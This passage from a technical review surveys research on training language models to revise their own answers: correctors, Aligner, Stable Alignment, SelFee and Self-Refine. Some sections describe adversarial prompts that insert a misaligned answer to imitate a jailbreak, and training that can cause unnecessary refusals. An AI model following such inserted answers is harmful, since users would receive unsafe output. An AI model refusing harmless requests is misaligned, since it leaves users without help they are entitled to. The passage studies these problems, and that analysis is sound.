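On GSM8K, a set of harder grade-school problems, the corrector made about a third of the right drafts wrong. This is unsurprising given its training data, which paired worse answers with better ones. When scores are only 0 or 1, a right answer can never be the worse of the two, so the corrector never saw a right draft that it should repeat. Revising still improved accuracy overall because the generator produced so few right drafts. If the corrector fixed wrong drafts and spoiled right ones at the same rates, revising would stop helping once the generator's accuracy exceeded about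 33%.

That matters for the study's GPT-3 results, in which the small corrector improved the answers of a model more than a hundred times larger. An instruction-trained version of GPT-3 went from 36.8% to 45.0% on GSM8K, and from 84.9% to 90.9% on the four arithmetic sets. The corrector revised only the wrong drafts in these tests. If it spoiled GPT-3's right answers as often as it spoiled GPT-Neo's, revising every draft would spoil about 13% of all answers on GSM8K while fixing 8%, and spoil about 8% on the arithmetic sets while fixing 6%. It might spoil GPT-3's answers less often, but we can't tell from the published accuracies. A separate corrector trained on GPT-3's own drafts did slightly better at revising the wrong ones, reaching 45.9% on GSM8K and 92.8% on the arithmetic sets.

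The generator never changed, so the improvement over its drafts can't come from better first answers, but it could come from adding a second model. The two 1.3-billion-parameter models combined are about as large as a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, which reached 18.8% on GSM8K when fine-tuned to answer in one attempt and 19.5% when also trained on programs it had sampled itself. The generator and corrector together reached 21.3%, which is about 13 points above the small generator alone but only about 2 points above the larger model.

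The choice of pairs mattered. On the four arithmetic sets, with only wrong drafts revised, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 62.4% when the researchers dropped the requirement that the second answer score higher. It fell only to 77.3% when they kept that requirement but ignored how much higher the second answer scored and how similar it was to the draft. At least in math, most of the benefit came from knowing which answer was better, and little came from closeness to the draft. Adding the corrector's own revisions to the pool raised the GSM8K figure from 17.6% to 24.0%.

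Feedback improved the results further. In math, with five rounds of revision on every draft, accuracy was 74.3% without feedback and 81.8% with it. This gain is hard to interpret because the model that wrote the feedback could see the correct solution, during testing as well as training. Welleck and colleagues present it only as a sign that a corrector can learn to use comments. The result is clearer for the task of writing a sentence that contains certain words, because a program can list the missing words without knowing any answer. Revision without feedback raised the share of required words from 91.4% in the drafts to 94.6%, and listing the missing words raised it to 95.9%.

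The experiment on offensive language compares training a corrector with training the model that writes the first answer. GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each harmless prompt, and an automatic service scored them for toxicity. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic was 52.0%. Training GPT-2 itself with reinforcement learning cut this to 4.4% with one algorithm and 3.5% with another. Leaving GPT-2 unchanged and having a corrector revise each continuation up to three times cut it to 2.6%. The same service supplied the training signal for all three methods, so each may have learned some of the service's quirks. The corrector did slightly better than reinforcement learning but needed several times the computation for each continuation.

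The corrector can lower a draft's score and still change what the draft says. In one example, a politician calls the Trump administration a "bunch of idiots". In the revision, the politician dismisses the administration's support for a trade agreement. This is more polite, but it is a different claim and would introduce an error into a news report.

Keeping the two models separate lets developers leave the generator unchanged, but they must also run and maintain a second model. Kumar and colleagues later tested a version called Pair-SFT, which trains a single model on such pairs to revise its own drafts.

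### Aligner: one corrector for many models

In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a corrector once and attached it to 11 models. They collected 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators then rewrote the answers to be more helpful, harmless and honest, which produced about 50,000 records of question, answer and correction. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections and people wrote about 27%.

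The researchers instructed GPT-4 to change each answer as little as possible, and not at all if it was already harmless. Before training the corrector on corrections, they also trained it to copy some answers unchanged, which improved the final results. Aligner's training therefore included drafts that should stay as they were, while the training of Welleck and colleagues' math corrector did not.

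The training goal is otherwise the same: minimize −log p(correction | question, original answer). Ji and colleagues connect this to the quality of the whole system. The probability that the system gives a certain final answer is a sum over every draft that the first model might write. A single draft contributes one term, and the sum can't be smaller than any of its terms:

log p_system(correction | question) ≥ log p_corrector(correction | question, draft) + log p_first(draft | question)

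Training the corrector raises the first term on the right without changing the second, so it raises a lower bound on the system's performance. This bound is very low because any particular draft is one of an enormous number of possible texts. The inequality shows why the researchers can train the corrector without changing the first model, but it guarantees little about the result.

Ji and colleagues report improvements as percentages, which are easy to misread. GPT-4 and human annotators compared each original answer with its correction, and the percentage is

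(wins − losses) / all comparisons

So the 17.5% gain in helpfulness for GPT-4 means that its corrected answers would win 58.75% of the time if there were no ties. The paper also gives two averages for the helpfulness gain of the 7-billion-parameter Aligner, 68.9% and 21.9%. The first matches the mean of its results on empathetic conversation and dialogue summaries, and the second matches the mean of its results on two sets of harmful or sensitive questions.

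The table shows net wins on those two sets of questions and average answer length for four of the 11 models. The lengths may come from a different size of Aligner.

| First model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | +63.9% | +36.2% | 26 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | +17.5% | +26.9% | 80 | 128 |
| Alpaca-7B | +36.6% | +58.9% | 67 | 66 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | −0.7% | +3.3% | 286 | 210 |

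Claude 2's answers gained the most in helpfulness and more than tripled in length, which suggests that the judges may have rewarded added text. When asked about brothels in Tokyo, GPT-4 refused in one short sentence. The corrected answer also refused, but it was a paragraph long and suggested local events as a way to meet people. Length doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. Alpaca's answers improved a good deal with no change in length, and on AlpacaEval, a test that corrects for length, a 2-billion-parameter Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate modestly, from 55.0% to 58.3%.

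Aligner helped less when an answer depended on knowledge or calculation. With the 7-billion-parameter version, GPT-4 gained 0.11% on a set of high school math problems and lost 1.2% on TruthfulQA. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to criticize and revise its own answers, its net gain in helpfulness was 26.6%, compared with 17.5% with Aligner, but its gain in harmlessness was 15.3%, compared with 26.9% with Aligner. Aligner seems to have added a particular standard of harmlessness more than a general ability to improve answers.

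Ji and colleagues tested whether Alpaca would do as well if it trained on the corrected answers directly. They fine-tuned one copy on those answers and left another unchanged, with Aligner correcting its output. The corrected answers from the unchanged copy won on helpfulness by a net 23.1%, while the two nearly tied on harmlessness, with a net difference of 0.4%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on Aligner's corrections of Alpaca's own answers. Its new, uncorrected answers beat its old ones by a net 63.7% on harmlessness, slightly more than Aligner achieved by correcting each answer. On helpfulness they gained 14.0%, less than half of Aligner's 36.6%.

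A model can apparently learn to give the safer answer directly, and the corrector then adds little safety. The corrector's remaining advantage in helpfulness may come from reading the draft or from being a stronger model, since Aligner started from Llama 2 and Alpaca from the older, weaker LLaMA.

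## May 2023: Realignment instructions from simulated discussions

The pairs in *Second Thoughts are Best* came from existing datasets, and few of the good answers were revisions of the bad ones. Ruibo Liu, who led that study, next had language models produce drafts, feedback and revisions by discussing questions with one another. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) called the method Stable Alignment in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*. They presented a revised version, *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, at a machine learning conference in 2024.

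The aim was again to align answers with human values. Of the three kinds of training record, the realignment instruction matters most for revision. This prompt includes a harmful or poor answer, along with a request for both feedback on that answer and a better one.

### A society of 100 agents

The simulation places 100 agents on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent is a language model with a memory of the questions it has answered. The researchers ran three such societies, using text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 (two later versions of GPT-3) and GPT-4. They took 9,662 contentious questions from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful and harmless models. A round goes like this:

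1. An agent receives a question. A program searches its memory for the most similar earlier question and, if the match is close enough, adds the old answer to the prompt, so that the agent's opinions stay consistent.
2. The agent writes a draft.
3. Some of the other agents read the draft, rate it from 1 to 7 and give their reasons.
4. The agent revises the draft with this feedback in view and stores the revision in its memory.
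5. Observers, which are copies of ChatGPT without a memory, rate both the draft and the revision.

The alignment rating measures whether the answer is harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, and the engagement rating measures how much the rater would love to continue talking to the agent. Without the engagement rating, an agent could probably score well by refusing every risky question in the same words.

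The simulation stops when the product of the two ratings no longer improves. Liu and colleagues call this point Pareto optimality, which normally means that neither rating could rise without the other falling. Their test is slightly different, since a move from 6 for alignment and 4 for engagement to 5 for both counts as progress. The product rises from 24 to 25 even though alignment gets worse.

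The researchers also compared societies built from different models. Agents with alignment training reached higher ratings in fewer rounds. Increasing GPT-3's size from 6.8 billion to 175 billion parameters made no significant difference. However, ChatGPT gave these ratings, and the agents in a society are less varied than 100 people would be. They run on the same model, and their prompts differ only in the agent's number and its remembered answers. Several agents may therefore approve of a revision because they all miss the same flaw.

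### Three kinds of training record

The logs yielded 169,000 records, each with an instruction, an optional input and an output. The counts below come from the project's code repository, *Stable Alignment*, and the example is invented.

| Kind | Records | Instruction | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 48,800 | A parcel for my neighbor came to my door. Can I keep it? | (none) | No, it belongs to your neighbor. Take it over, or leave a note. |
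| Self-critic | 94,600 | Rate this answer to the question about the parcel and explain the rating. | Keep it. They'll get a refund. | Rating: 2. The parcel is someone else's property, and the shop would pay for the refund. |
| Realignment | 25,600 | A parcel for my neighbor came to my door. Can I keep it? | Keep it. They'll get a refund. | This answer encourages taking someone else's property. A better answer: No, it belongs to your neighbor. Take it over, or leave a note. |

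The model trains on imitation first, then on self-critic records, then on realignment. The order matters because a realignment output begins with feedback, which the model must first learn to write.

Self-critic records contain both good and bad answers, so the model practices approving answers. In realignment records, the answer in the prompt is always bad, so they include no examples of a good draft that the model should leave alone. The same is true of the training records for Welleck and colleagues' math corrector.

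The model being trained was Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that had already trained on 52,000 examples of following instructions. The researchers kept LLaMA out of the simulation because a model that trains on its own output can deteriorate, so Alpaca learned to revise flawed drafts from OpenAI's models rather than its own. Of the 25,600 realignment records, 18,200 came from the text-davinci-002 society and only 4,000 from the GPT-4 society, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote fewer bad drafts.

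### The contrastive loss

Self-critic training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For imitation and realignment, the researchers wanted to use the low-rated answers too, so they grouped four outputs for the same prompt, one with the highest rating and three with lower ones. Training minimizes

loss = J_best + λ · Σ max(J_best − Jᵢ + (r_best − rᵢ) · M, 0)

J is the ordinary fine-tuning loss of an answer (low for a probable one), and r is its rating. The sum runs over the three lower-rated answers, and λ and M are constants. The first term makes the best answer more likely. Each term in the sum makes a worse answer less likely relative to the best one, until its loss exceeds the best answer's by (r_best − rᵢ) · M, a margin that grows with the difference in rating.

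Suppose that M is 1, λ is 0.2, and the parcel question has these four answers. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Rating | J | Margin | J_best − Jᵢ + margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it to your neighbor | 7 | 2.0 | | | |
| Ask the carrier to collect it | 6 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait and see if anyone asks | 4 | 3.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Keep it | 2 | 7.5 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The penalties add up to 2.5, so the loss is 2.0 + 0.2 · 2.5 = 2.5. "Keep it" is already so unlikely that it adds no penalty, but the other two still do, so training will make them less likely.

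A larger margin makes the model spend longer unlearning a low-rated answer. Liu and colleagues describe this as making the model work harder, but as long as a penalty is above zero, lowering J_best or raising Jᵢ by some amount reduces the penalty by that same amount, whatever the margin. The answers rated 6 and 4 therefore carry equal weight in training at this point, although one penalty is four times the other. The rating only determines when the penalty stops affecting training.

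That makes the choice of M important, and the published settings differ. The repository's training command sets it to 10, while *Model Card for So(cially)-Good LM*, which accompanies the released model, gives 1. If J is an average over tokens, then with M at 10 an answer rated one point below the best would have to become about 22,000 times less likely per token before its penalty reached zero. In practice that would almost never happen, and the difference between a rating of 6 and a rating of 2 would hardly matter.

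The paper's pseudocode also differs from its formula. It averages the three values first and replaces the average with zero only if it is negative. In the example, the average is (0.5 + 2.0 − 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67, and the loss is about 2.13. In this version, an answer that is already very unlikely can offset the penalty for one that isn't.

Alignment ratings fell when the researchers penalized bad answers too heavily, either by raising λ above 0.2 or by using more than three low-rated answers. The text also became less predictable to a larger LLaMA model, which usually means that it reads less naturally.

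### What realignment added

Two of the tests use 200 questions from Anthropic's dataset that did not appear in the simulation. People rated the model's answers for alignment from 1 to 10. In the ordinary test, the prompt is just the question. The adversarial test adds a misaligned answer after the question to imitate a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The remaining tests supply ready-made answers and measure how often the model favors the better one.

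| Training | Ordinary (1–10) | Adversarial (1–10) | Moral Stories | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| + fine-tuning on good answers only | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| + imitation | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| + imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| + imitation, self-critic and realignment | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

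Adding realignment raised the adversarial score from 6.59 to 8.23 and the ordinary score from 6.56 to 7.35. On ETHICS, a set of requests and excuses, accuracy rose only from 0.64 to 0.65.

The adversarial prompts have almost the same form as the realignment instructions, since both consist of a question followed by a bad answer. The largest gain therefore came in the situation the model was trained on. The gain is still useful, because people do put bad answers into prompts, but it is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks in general. In a separate test with prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, Stable Alignment as a whole raised Alpaca's score from 10.6 to 13.7, where higher is better. The researchers didn't report how much of that increase came from realignment.

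An earlier step raised the adversarial score even more, from 3.49 with fine-tuning on good answers alone to 6.27 with imitation and the contrastive loss. No imitation record has a bad answer in its prompt, so practice with such prompts can't explain the improvement. Learning to avoid low-rated answers was apparently enough to stop the model from following many of the bad examples in its prompts.

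The fully trained model also scored higher with a bad answer in the prompt than without one, which is odd. Training on realignment instructions may not be the reason, since ChatGPT shows the same pattern, with 7.72 on the ordinary test and 8.43 on the adversarial one. So does the larger of two PaLM 2 models from Google, which scored 7.33 and 8.31 before any Stable Alignment training. The bad answer may make it more obvious that a question is risky. Stable Alignment seems to have given weaker models a resistance to bad answers that stronger ones already had. It raised the smaller PaLM 2's adversarial score from 4.34 to 8.39, but the larger one's only from 8.31 to 8.44.

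The ordinary test measures the quality of a first answer, because the prompt contains nothing to revise. The 0.79 gain on this test may come from practice at revising or just from seeing more good answers, since each realignment record ends with one. The researchers didn't report results for a model trained on the same records without the bad answers, which would distinguish between these explanations. They always added realignment after self-critic training, so its effect without that stage is unknown.

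None of these tests has the model write a draft and then revise it. The adversarial test comes closest, but the model didn't write the bad answer in that prompt and isn't asked to revise it. No test includes a good answer in the prompt. The study therefore does not estimate how often the model would fix its own bad drafts or make its good ones worse.

### Other ways to use the same data

Liu and colleagues trained the same base model on the simulation data with four other methods. TRLX is an open-source version of reinforcement learning with a reward model. Chain-of-Hindsight fine-tunes a model on answers paired with verbal judgments of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, without a reward model. RRHF trains the model to give higher-ranked answers higher probabilities.

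| Method | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| TRLX | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| Chain-of-Hindsight | 6.13 | 5.72 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, all stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |

With imitation alone, Stable Alignment scored about the same as RRHF on both tests and slightly below DPO on the ordinary test. So the new loss did not clearly improve on existing ways to learn from ranked answers, and most of Stable Alignment's lead came from realignment.

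The comparison may not be entirely fair to the other methods. DPO and RRHF can learn from any prompt that has a better and a worse reply, including prompts that contain a bad answer. The paper describes the simulation data as available to every method, but it doesn't say whether the others trained on realignment prompts. If they didn't, the adversarial scores reflect differences in training data more than differences in method.

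In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred Stable Alignment's answers to those of each method above. They judged its answers at least as good as ChatGPT's 66% of the time on ordinary questions and 69% on adversarial ones. In a separate survey, 206 people in the United States rated the two about equally harmless (5.52 and 5.69 out of 7) and found Stable Alignment more engaging (4.68 compared with 4.15).

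### Did the discussion matter?

To test whether the simulation needed a hundred agents, the researchers ran it with only one, which had no peers to give it feedback. Alpaca trained on the resulting data scored 7.22 on the ordinary test, compared with 7.35 for the full society and 5.49 without any of this training, so the single agent's data produced over 90% of the gain. On prompts that draw out toxic text, Alpaca scored 11.5 with the single agent's data and 13.7 with the full society's, and the single agent's data produced less than a third of the gain. Results for LLaMA 2 were similar. The discussion seems to have helped mainly with hostile prompts.

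The agents didn't need to be especially well aligned. When all of them ran on models such as text-davinci-002, which had no training with a reward model, the results stayed within 0.04 points on the ordinary and adversarial tests. But ChatGPT was the observer, and its ratings determined which answers counted as good. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) classes learning from social interaction as feedback from an environment, separate from imitating a stronger model. The two differ little here, because the environment consists of stronger models.

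In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*, Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tried to do without that help. One model with no alignment training writes a draft, then plays the role of everyone the draft would affect, and even of objects such as a bank. It uses the imagined consequences to criticize and revise the draft. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give the revision directly, as in Constitutional AI. In 875 human ratings, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way was rated above GPT-4 on alignment with human values.

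### Limits

Liu and colleagues point out that the simulation treats social norms as fixed and may mostly reflect mainstream judgments, since it relies on widely used models. They worked almost entirely in English. The trained model sometimes gave generic answers, which they attribute partly to LLaMA's small size. It handled only single questions. They suggest training on longer conversations could teach it to find out what a user wants before refusing a request that only looks dangerous.

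Training in which the answer in the prompt is always too permissive is likely to cause unnecessary refusals. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) introduces *RECAP*, a later reinforcement learning method that also includes the opposite mistake. It applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For some of the training prompts, the researchers start the reasoning with a flawed passage from another model, which is unsafe if the request is harmful and too cautious if the request is harmless. The model being trained continues from there and receives a high reward only if it changes course and ends with a good answer. As in a realignment instruction, the mistake is not the model's own, but here it appears in the model's reasoning, and the model has to detect it without being asked for feedback.

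## May 2023: Revision dialogues written by a stronger model until it stops

Ye, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *SelFee*, trained a model to judge whether its answer needs another revision by including that judgment in the training data. The model writes an answer, comments on it, states whether it needs revising, and revises it until its feedback calls for no more changes. Constitutional AI always ran four rounds of revision, and a realignment record ends after one, so neither teaches a model to make this judgment. The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, released SelFee on May 31, 2023, in two sizes built on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA.

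Ye and colleagues wanted a small model to revise its own answers without examples in its prompt. To train it, they had a stronger model, ChatGPT, write revision dialogues that alternate answers and feedback until the feedback calls for no further change. *Self-Refine* (2023) had already used a similar loop through prompting alone.

### How ChatGPT wrote the dialogues

A dialogue grows in these steps:

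1. ChatGPT answers a question.
2. In a second request, it writes feedback on the answer and states whether a revision is necessary.
3. If so, it receives the question, the answer and the feedback, and writes a revision along with new feedback.
4. The third step repeats until the feedback asks for no more changes or the dialogue reaches a maximum number of rounds.

The team gives the maximum in its documentation, which the developer TheBloke reprinted in *Kaist AI's Selfee 13B GGML* alongside compressed copies of the model. A dialogue that reached the maximum could end without an approved answer. The researchers also cut off dialogues that needed more than 4,096 tokens, the limit of ChatGPT's API.

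If ChatGPT approved its first answer, the record ended there. Unlike the realignment records, SelFee's training data therefore include first answers that should be left unchanged.

The 178,000 records draw on five sources. The counts below are rounded.

| Source | Records | Questions | Did ChatGPT see the correct answer when giving feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 55,000 | Opening questions from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online | No |
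| Alpaca | 52,000 | Instructions generated by text-davinci-003 | No |
| Code | 30,000 | Four sets of programming problems | Yes |
| Math | 26,000 | Three sets of problems, including GSM8K | Yes |
| Flan | 16,000 | Ten examples per task from a large collection of language tasks | Yes |

About 40% of the records therefore show ChatGPT revising with outside information. SelFee gets no outside information at inference, so it has to do intrinsic self-correction, which is harder than what ChatGPT did in those records.

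The difference matters most for the feedback. Suppose ChatGPT gets 30 out of 100 similar math problems wrong. Because it has the correct answers, it can mark those 30 for revision and write feedback that points to an error. A learner that can't tell right solutions from wrong ones may still learn to object to about 30% of its own solutions, but with little relation to which ones are wrong, and it may name errors that aren't there.

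### One output with its own stopping point

Here is an invented record in SelFee's format.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does cutting an onion make people cry? |
| Draft | Cutting an onion releases a gas. |
| Feedback | This is correct, but it doesn't explain how the gas causes tears. Revision is needed. |
| Revision 1 | Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates the eyes, which produce tears to wash it away. |
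| Feedback | The answer now explains the cause. Revision is not needed. |

The question is the only part that serves purely as context. Ye and colleagues trained LLaMA to write everything after it as one continuous text. For a dialogue with one revision, leaving out the final feedback, training makes this sum larger:

log p(draft | question) + log p(feedback | question, draft) + log p(revision | question, draft, feedback)

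The first term trains the model on ChatGPT's answers in the ordinary way, and the other two train it to revise, so a better final answer from SelFee could come from any of the three.

The first term also covers drafts that ChatGPT later rejected. The risk to first answers is smaller here than in the pens example, because even ChatGPT's rejected drafts were probably better than what LLaMA would have written.

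SelFee also generates the decision to stop as text. It ends its output if the feedback ends with "Revision is not needed." and writes a revision if the feedback ends with "Revision is needed." SelFee is predicting what ChatGPT would write, based on examples in which ChatGPT judged its own answers rather than LLaMA's.

Some long dialogues were probably cut short during training. The training settings allowed 2,048 tokens per record, half the limit that applied when ChatGPT wrote the dialogues. If the training program cut off longer records, as such programs commonly do, the learner wasn't trained on the final approval in the dialogues that needed the most revision.

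### Requiring more revisions

Because the decision is a fixed phrase, a program can overrule it. When SelFee writes "Revision is not needed." too early, the program changes the phrase to "Revision is needed." and lets the model continue. The program leaves the rest of the feedback unchanged, so SelFee may have to find something to change in an answer it has just rated accurate and complete.

Ye and colleagues tested this on 80 varied questions that the developers of Vicuna, another LLaMA-based model, had compiled. GPT-4 scored SelFee's and ChatGPT's answers to each question out of ten. It scored each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because it tends to give higher scores to answers in one position. The result is SelFee's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's, so a figure above 100 means that GPT-4 scored SelFee's answers higher on average.

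Requiring at least three revisions gave the 13-billion-parameter model its best result. The smaller model scored 101.4 with that minimum, while the larger model scored 98.2 when no revisions were required, though it could still revise.

The researchers suggest that extra computation when a model is used may improve answers more than a larger model would, but their comparison doesn't hold computation equal. The smaller model uses roughly half as much computation per token, but with three revisions it writes four answers and the feedback on them. If the texts are of similar length and the larger model writes only one answer, the smaller model uses about twice as much computation in total. Its practical advantage is that it fits on cheaper hardware.

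The comparison with ChatGPT is also uneven. SelFee scored 101.4 when its revised answers were compared with single answers from ChatGPT, its teacher, which could also have revised its answers.

### Why forcing helped SelFee and hurt ChatGPT

While collecting the data, the team noticed that more revisions didn't always improve ChatGPT's answers. Making it revise an answer it had marked as finished lowered the quality, though they report no figures for this. They attribute the difference between ChatGPT and SelFee to SelFee's training, in which it learned to revise using its own feedback.

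If that were the whole explanation, models without such training should gain little from being made to revise. Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Democratizing LLMs* with five open models on the same 80 questions, again with GPT-4 as the judge and ChatGPT as the reference. They used a general prompt to have each model criticize its answer, then a second prompt to have it write a better one.

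| Model | Draft | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Airoboros-7B | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 89.3 | 99.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 94.5 | 101.7 |
| GPT4X-Alpasta-30B | 92.7 | 102.6 |
| Guanaco-65B | 98.2 | 103.5 |

Four of the five models gained between 5 and 11 points from prompting alone. Vicuna-13B ended slightly above the 101.4 that SelFee's smaller model reached with at least three revisions. A model can therefore gain this much on this test without revision training.

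The base-rate effect offers another explanation. If 90% of ChatGPT's approved answers are good, a forced revision has to be more than nine times as likely to fix a bad answer as to spoil a good one. For a weaker model with 60% good answers, it only has to be more than 1.5 times as likely. These figures are invented, but a LLaMA-based model very probably had more bad answers to fix. This can't be the full explanation either, because Guanaco-65B started close to ChatGPT's level and still gained 5 points.

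ChatGPT's decisions to stop may also have been more reliable than SelFee's. ChatGPT was given the correct answers to the math, code and Flan questions, so the answers it approved were usually right, and forcing another revision could do little except damage them. SelFee imitated these verdicts without having the correct answers, so overruling it did less harm. How much this matters depends on which of ChatGPT's revisions the team meant, and they don't specify.

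Finally, the two observations may rest on different standards of quality. GPT-4 scored SelFee's answers to mostly open-ended questions, which often have no single right answer and where added detail can raise the score. On a math problem, changing a right answer makes it wrong. The untrained models' results fit this explanation well. Vicuna-7B improved by 25 points on questions about hypothetical situations and 14 on common sense, but lost 5 on math and 4 on coding.

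### A gap of three points

A difference of 3.2 percentage points is small for this test. If ChatGPT averaged 8.5 out of ten, the difference would be about a quarter of a point. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, used the same questions and judge and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which show how far chance could plausibly have moved a score. For most models, the intervals were about 4 to 5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions can be somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Even so, the smaller SelFee's lead could easily be due to chance.

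The *QLoRA* experiments also show how much the order of the answers can matter. Vicuna-13B scored 91.2 when its answer came second and 98.7 when it came first. Averaging the two scores, as the SelFee team did, corrects for order but not for GPT-4's other biases. People ranked Guanaco-7B third out of eight systems on these questions, while GPT-4 ranked it last. Across all eight systems, the two rankings agreed only moderately.

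The study lacks the control needed to show what revision training contributed, and even a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Ye and colleagues compared SelFee with LLaMA, Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco, none of which was trained on the same 178,000 questions with ordinary answers. Vicuna comes closest, but its 70,000 shared conversations amount to less than half as many training records, with no added collections of math and code, so SelFee's lead over it could come from the extra data. Ye and colleagues could also have asked a model trained on only the questions and final answers to revise its work. This would have shown whether SelFee learned anything from the dialogues that such a model couldn't already do when asked.

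The prompted Vicuna models are only a rough substitute for this control, because they were trained on different questions and the two teams ran their tests separately. At least for Vicuna-13B's first answers, different teams got similar scores. Shashidhar and colleagues measured 94.5, and *QLoRA* reports 94.9.

### What the feedback asked for

Three revisions may also simply make an answer longer. The SelFee announcement doesn't give the lengths of the final answers, but it describes the model as especially good at creative writing and long texts. A separate study of SelFee's feedback supports the suspicion that the revisions add length.

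In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model at Meta to criticize answers and compared its feedback with feedback on the same answers from Alpaca, ChatGPT and the smaller SelFee model. People rated the feedback from 1 to 7, where 4 means it correctly judges whether the answer is right, and 3 means it is vague or answers the question instead of commenting. SelFee averaged between 3.3 and 3.9 on each of the seven sets of questions, even though it had trained on some of the questions, including 33 of the 50 in one set. ChatGPT averaged between 4.0 and 4.6.

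Wang and colleagues found that SelFee often made minor, general suggestions, such as adding more examples to an answer that already had plenty. One answer said that frogs eat insects and small invertebrates, and that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. The answer key mentioned only insects. SelFee's feedback described the answer as accurate, suggested adding more specific details and ended with "Revision is needed." A revision following this advice would be longer and would probably still contain the doubtful claim about fruit and nectar. SelFee could also find real errors. When an answer listed the stock market among investments with no risk, its feedback stated that such investments always carry some risk.

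GPT-4 was much more generous than the human raters, giving SelFee's feedback an average of 5.5. It ranked SelFee slightly above Meta's model, while people ranked SelFee lower on every set of questions. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 routinely gave high scores to the requests for more examples, which usually didn't mislead people. GPT-4 was judging feedback in this study and answers in the SelFee test, but a judge that approves of asking for unnecessary examples may well approve of the revision that adds them.

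This doesn't prove that SelFee's revisions were worse than its drafts, since extra detail can help a reader, particularly if the draft was thin. But given the study, a higher score from GPT-4 can't safely be taken as a sign that SelFee had found and fixed its mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested SelFee's feedback on answers from other sources, which may differ from the ones it writes itself.

### Math, facts and code

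Ye and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses. They called their test too small, inconsistent and unreliable, and asked readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They also reported that SelFee did worse than ChatGPT at math, reasoning, factual questions and coding. They attributed this to its base model, LLaMA, and called for better ones.

The overall scores hardly reflect this weakness, because only three of the 80 questions are about math and seven about coding. A model could fail all three math questions and lose less than 4 points overall. Almost a third of SelFee's training records concerned math or code, so a lack of examples did not cause the weakness. A teacher model that sees the correct answer can show what a corrected solution looks like, but the student model still has to find the error and work out the right result without seeing that answer.

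Two months later, a team with many of the same members published a broader test, *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023). They collected 1,740 questions from 122 datasets and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5 on separate skills. The larger SelFee scored higher than Vicuna-13B on insightfulness, completeness and two measures of logic, and about the same or lower on the other skills. The researchers concluded that self-feedback and revision had improved insightfulness and completeness but hadn't narrowed the gap to proprietary models in logical thinking and background knowledge.

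One would expect a gain in completeness from feedback with repeated requests for more. The gain may be a real benefit, since the scoring rewards breadth and depth of coverage, but it also depends on length, as the FLASK team recognized when they left completeness out of their test for length bias. The better logic scores are harder to attribute to revision, because SelFee's training data included 56,000 math and code records that Vicuna's did not. Later in 2023, Yu, Peng and colleagues found in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* that a small model did worse on four reasoning tasks after learning from a large model's revisions than after learning from worked solutions alone.

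## From 2023: What happens when a model without revision training is asked to revise

Vicuna-13B scored about the same as SelFee when simply asked to criticize and improve its answer. Any method of revision training has to beat what the same model can already do when asked to revise. Estimates of that baseline have ranged from large gains to large losses, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their tests.

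### Self-Refine

In March 2023, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues described the standard prompted loop in *Self-Refine*. It uses one model and three prompts:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A second prompt asks for feedback that points to a particular part of the draft and names an action that would improve it.
3. A third prompt asks for a revision, with all the earlier answers and feedback in view.

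The last two steps repeat until the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough, up to four times. Each prompt contains a few worked examples. In one case, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the feedback is to use the formula N(N + 1)/2 instead, and the revision does.

The researchers tried the loop with three OpenAI models on seven tasks. These are the results for two of the models:

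| Task | ChatGPT, draft | ChatGPT, revised | GPT-4, draft | GPT-4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 11.4 | 43.2 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | 40.1 | 59.9 | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code readable | 27.7 | 63.1 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | 27.2 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 56.0 |
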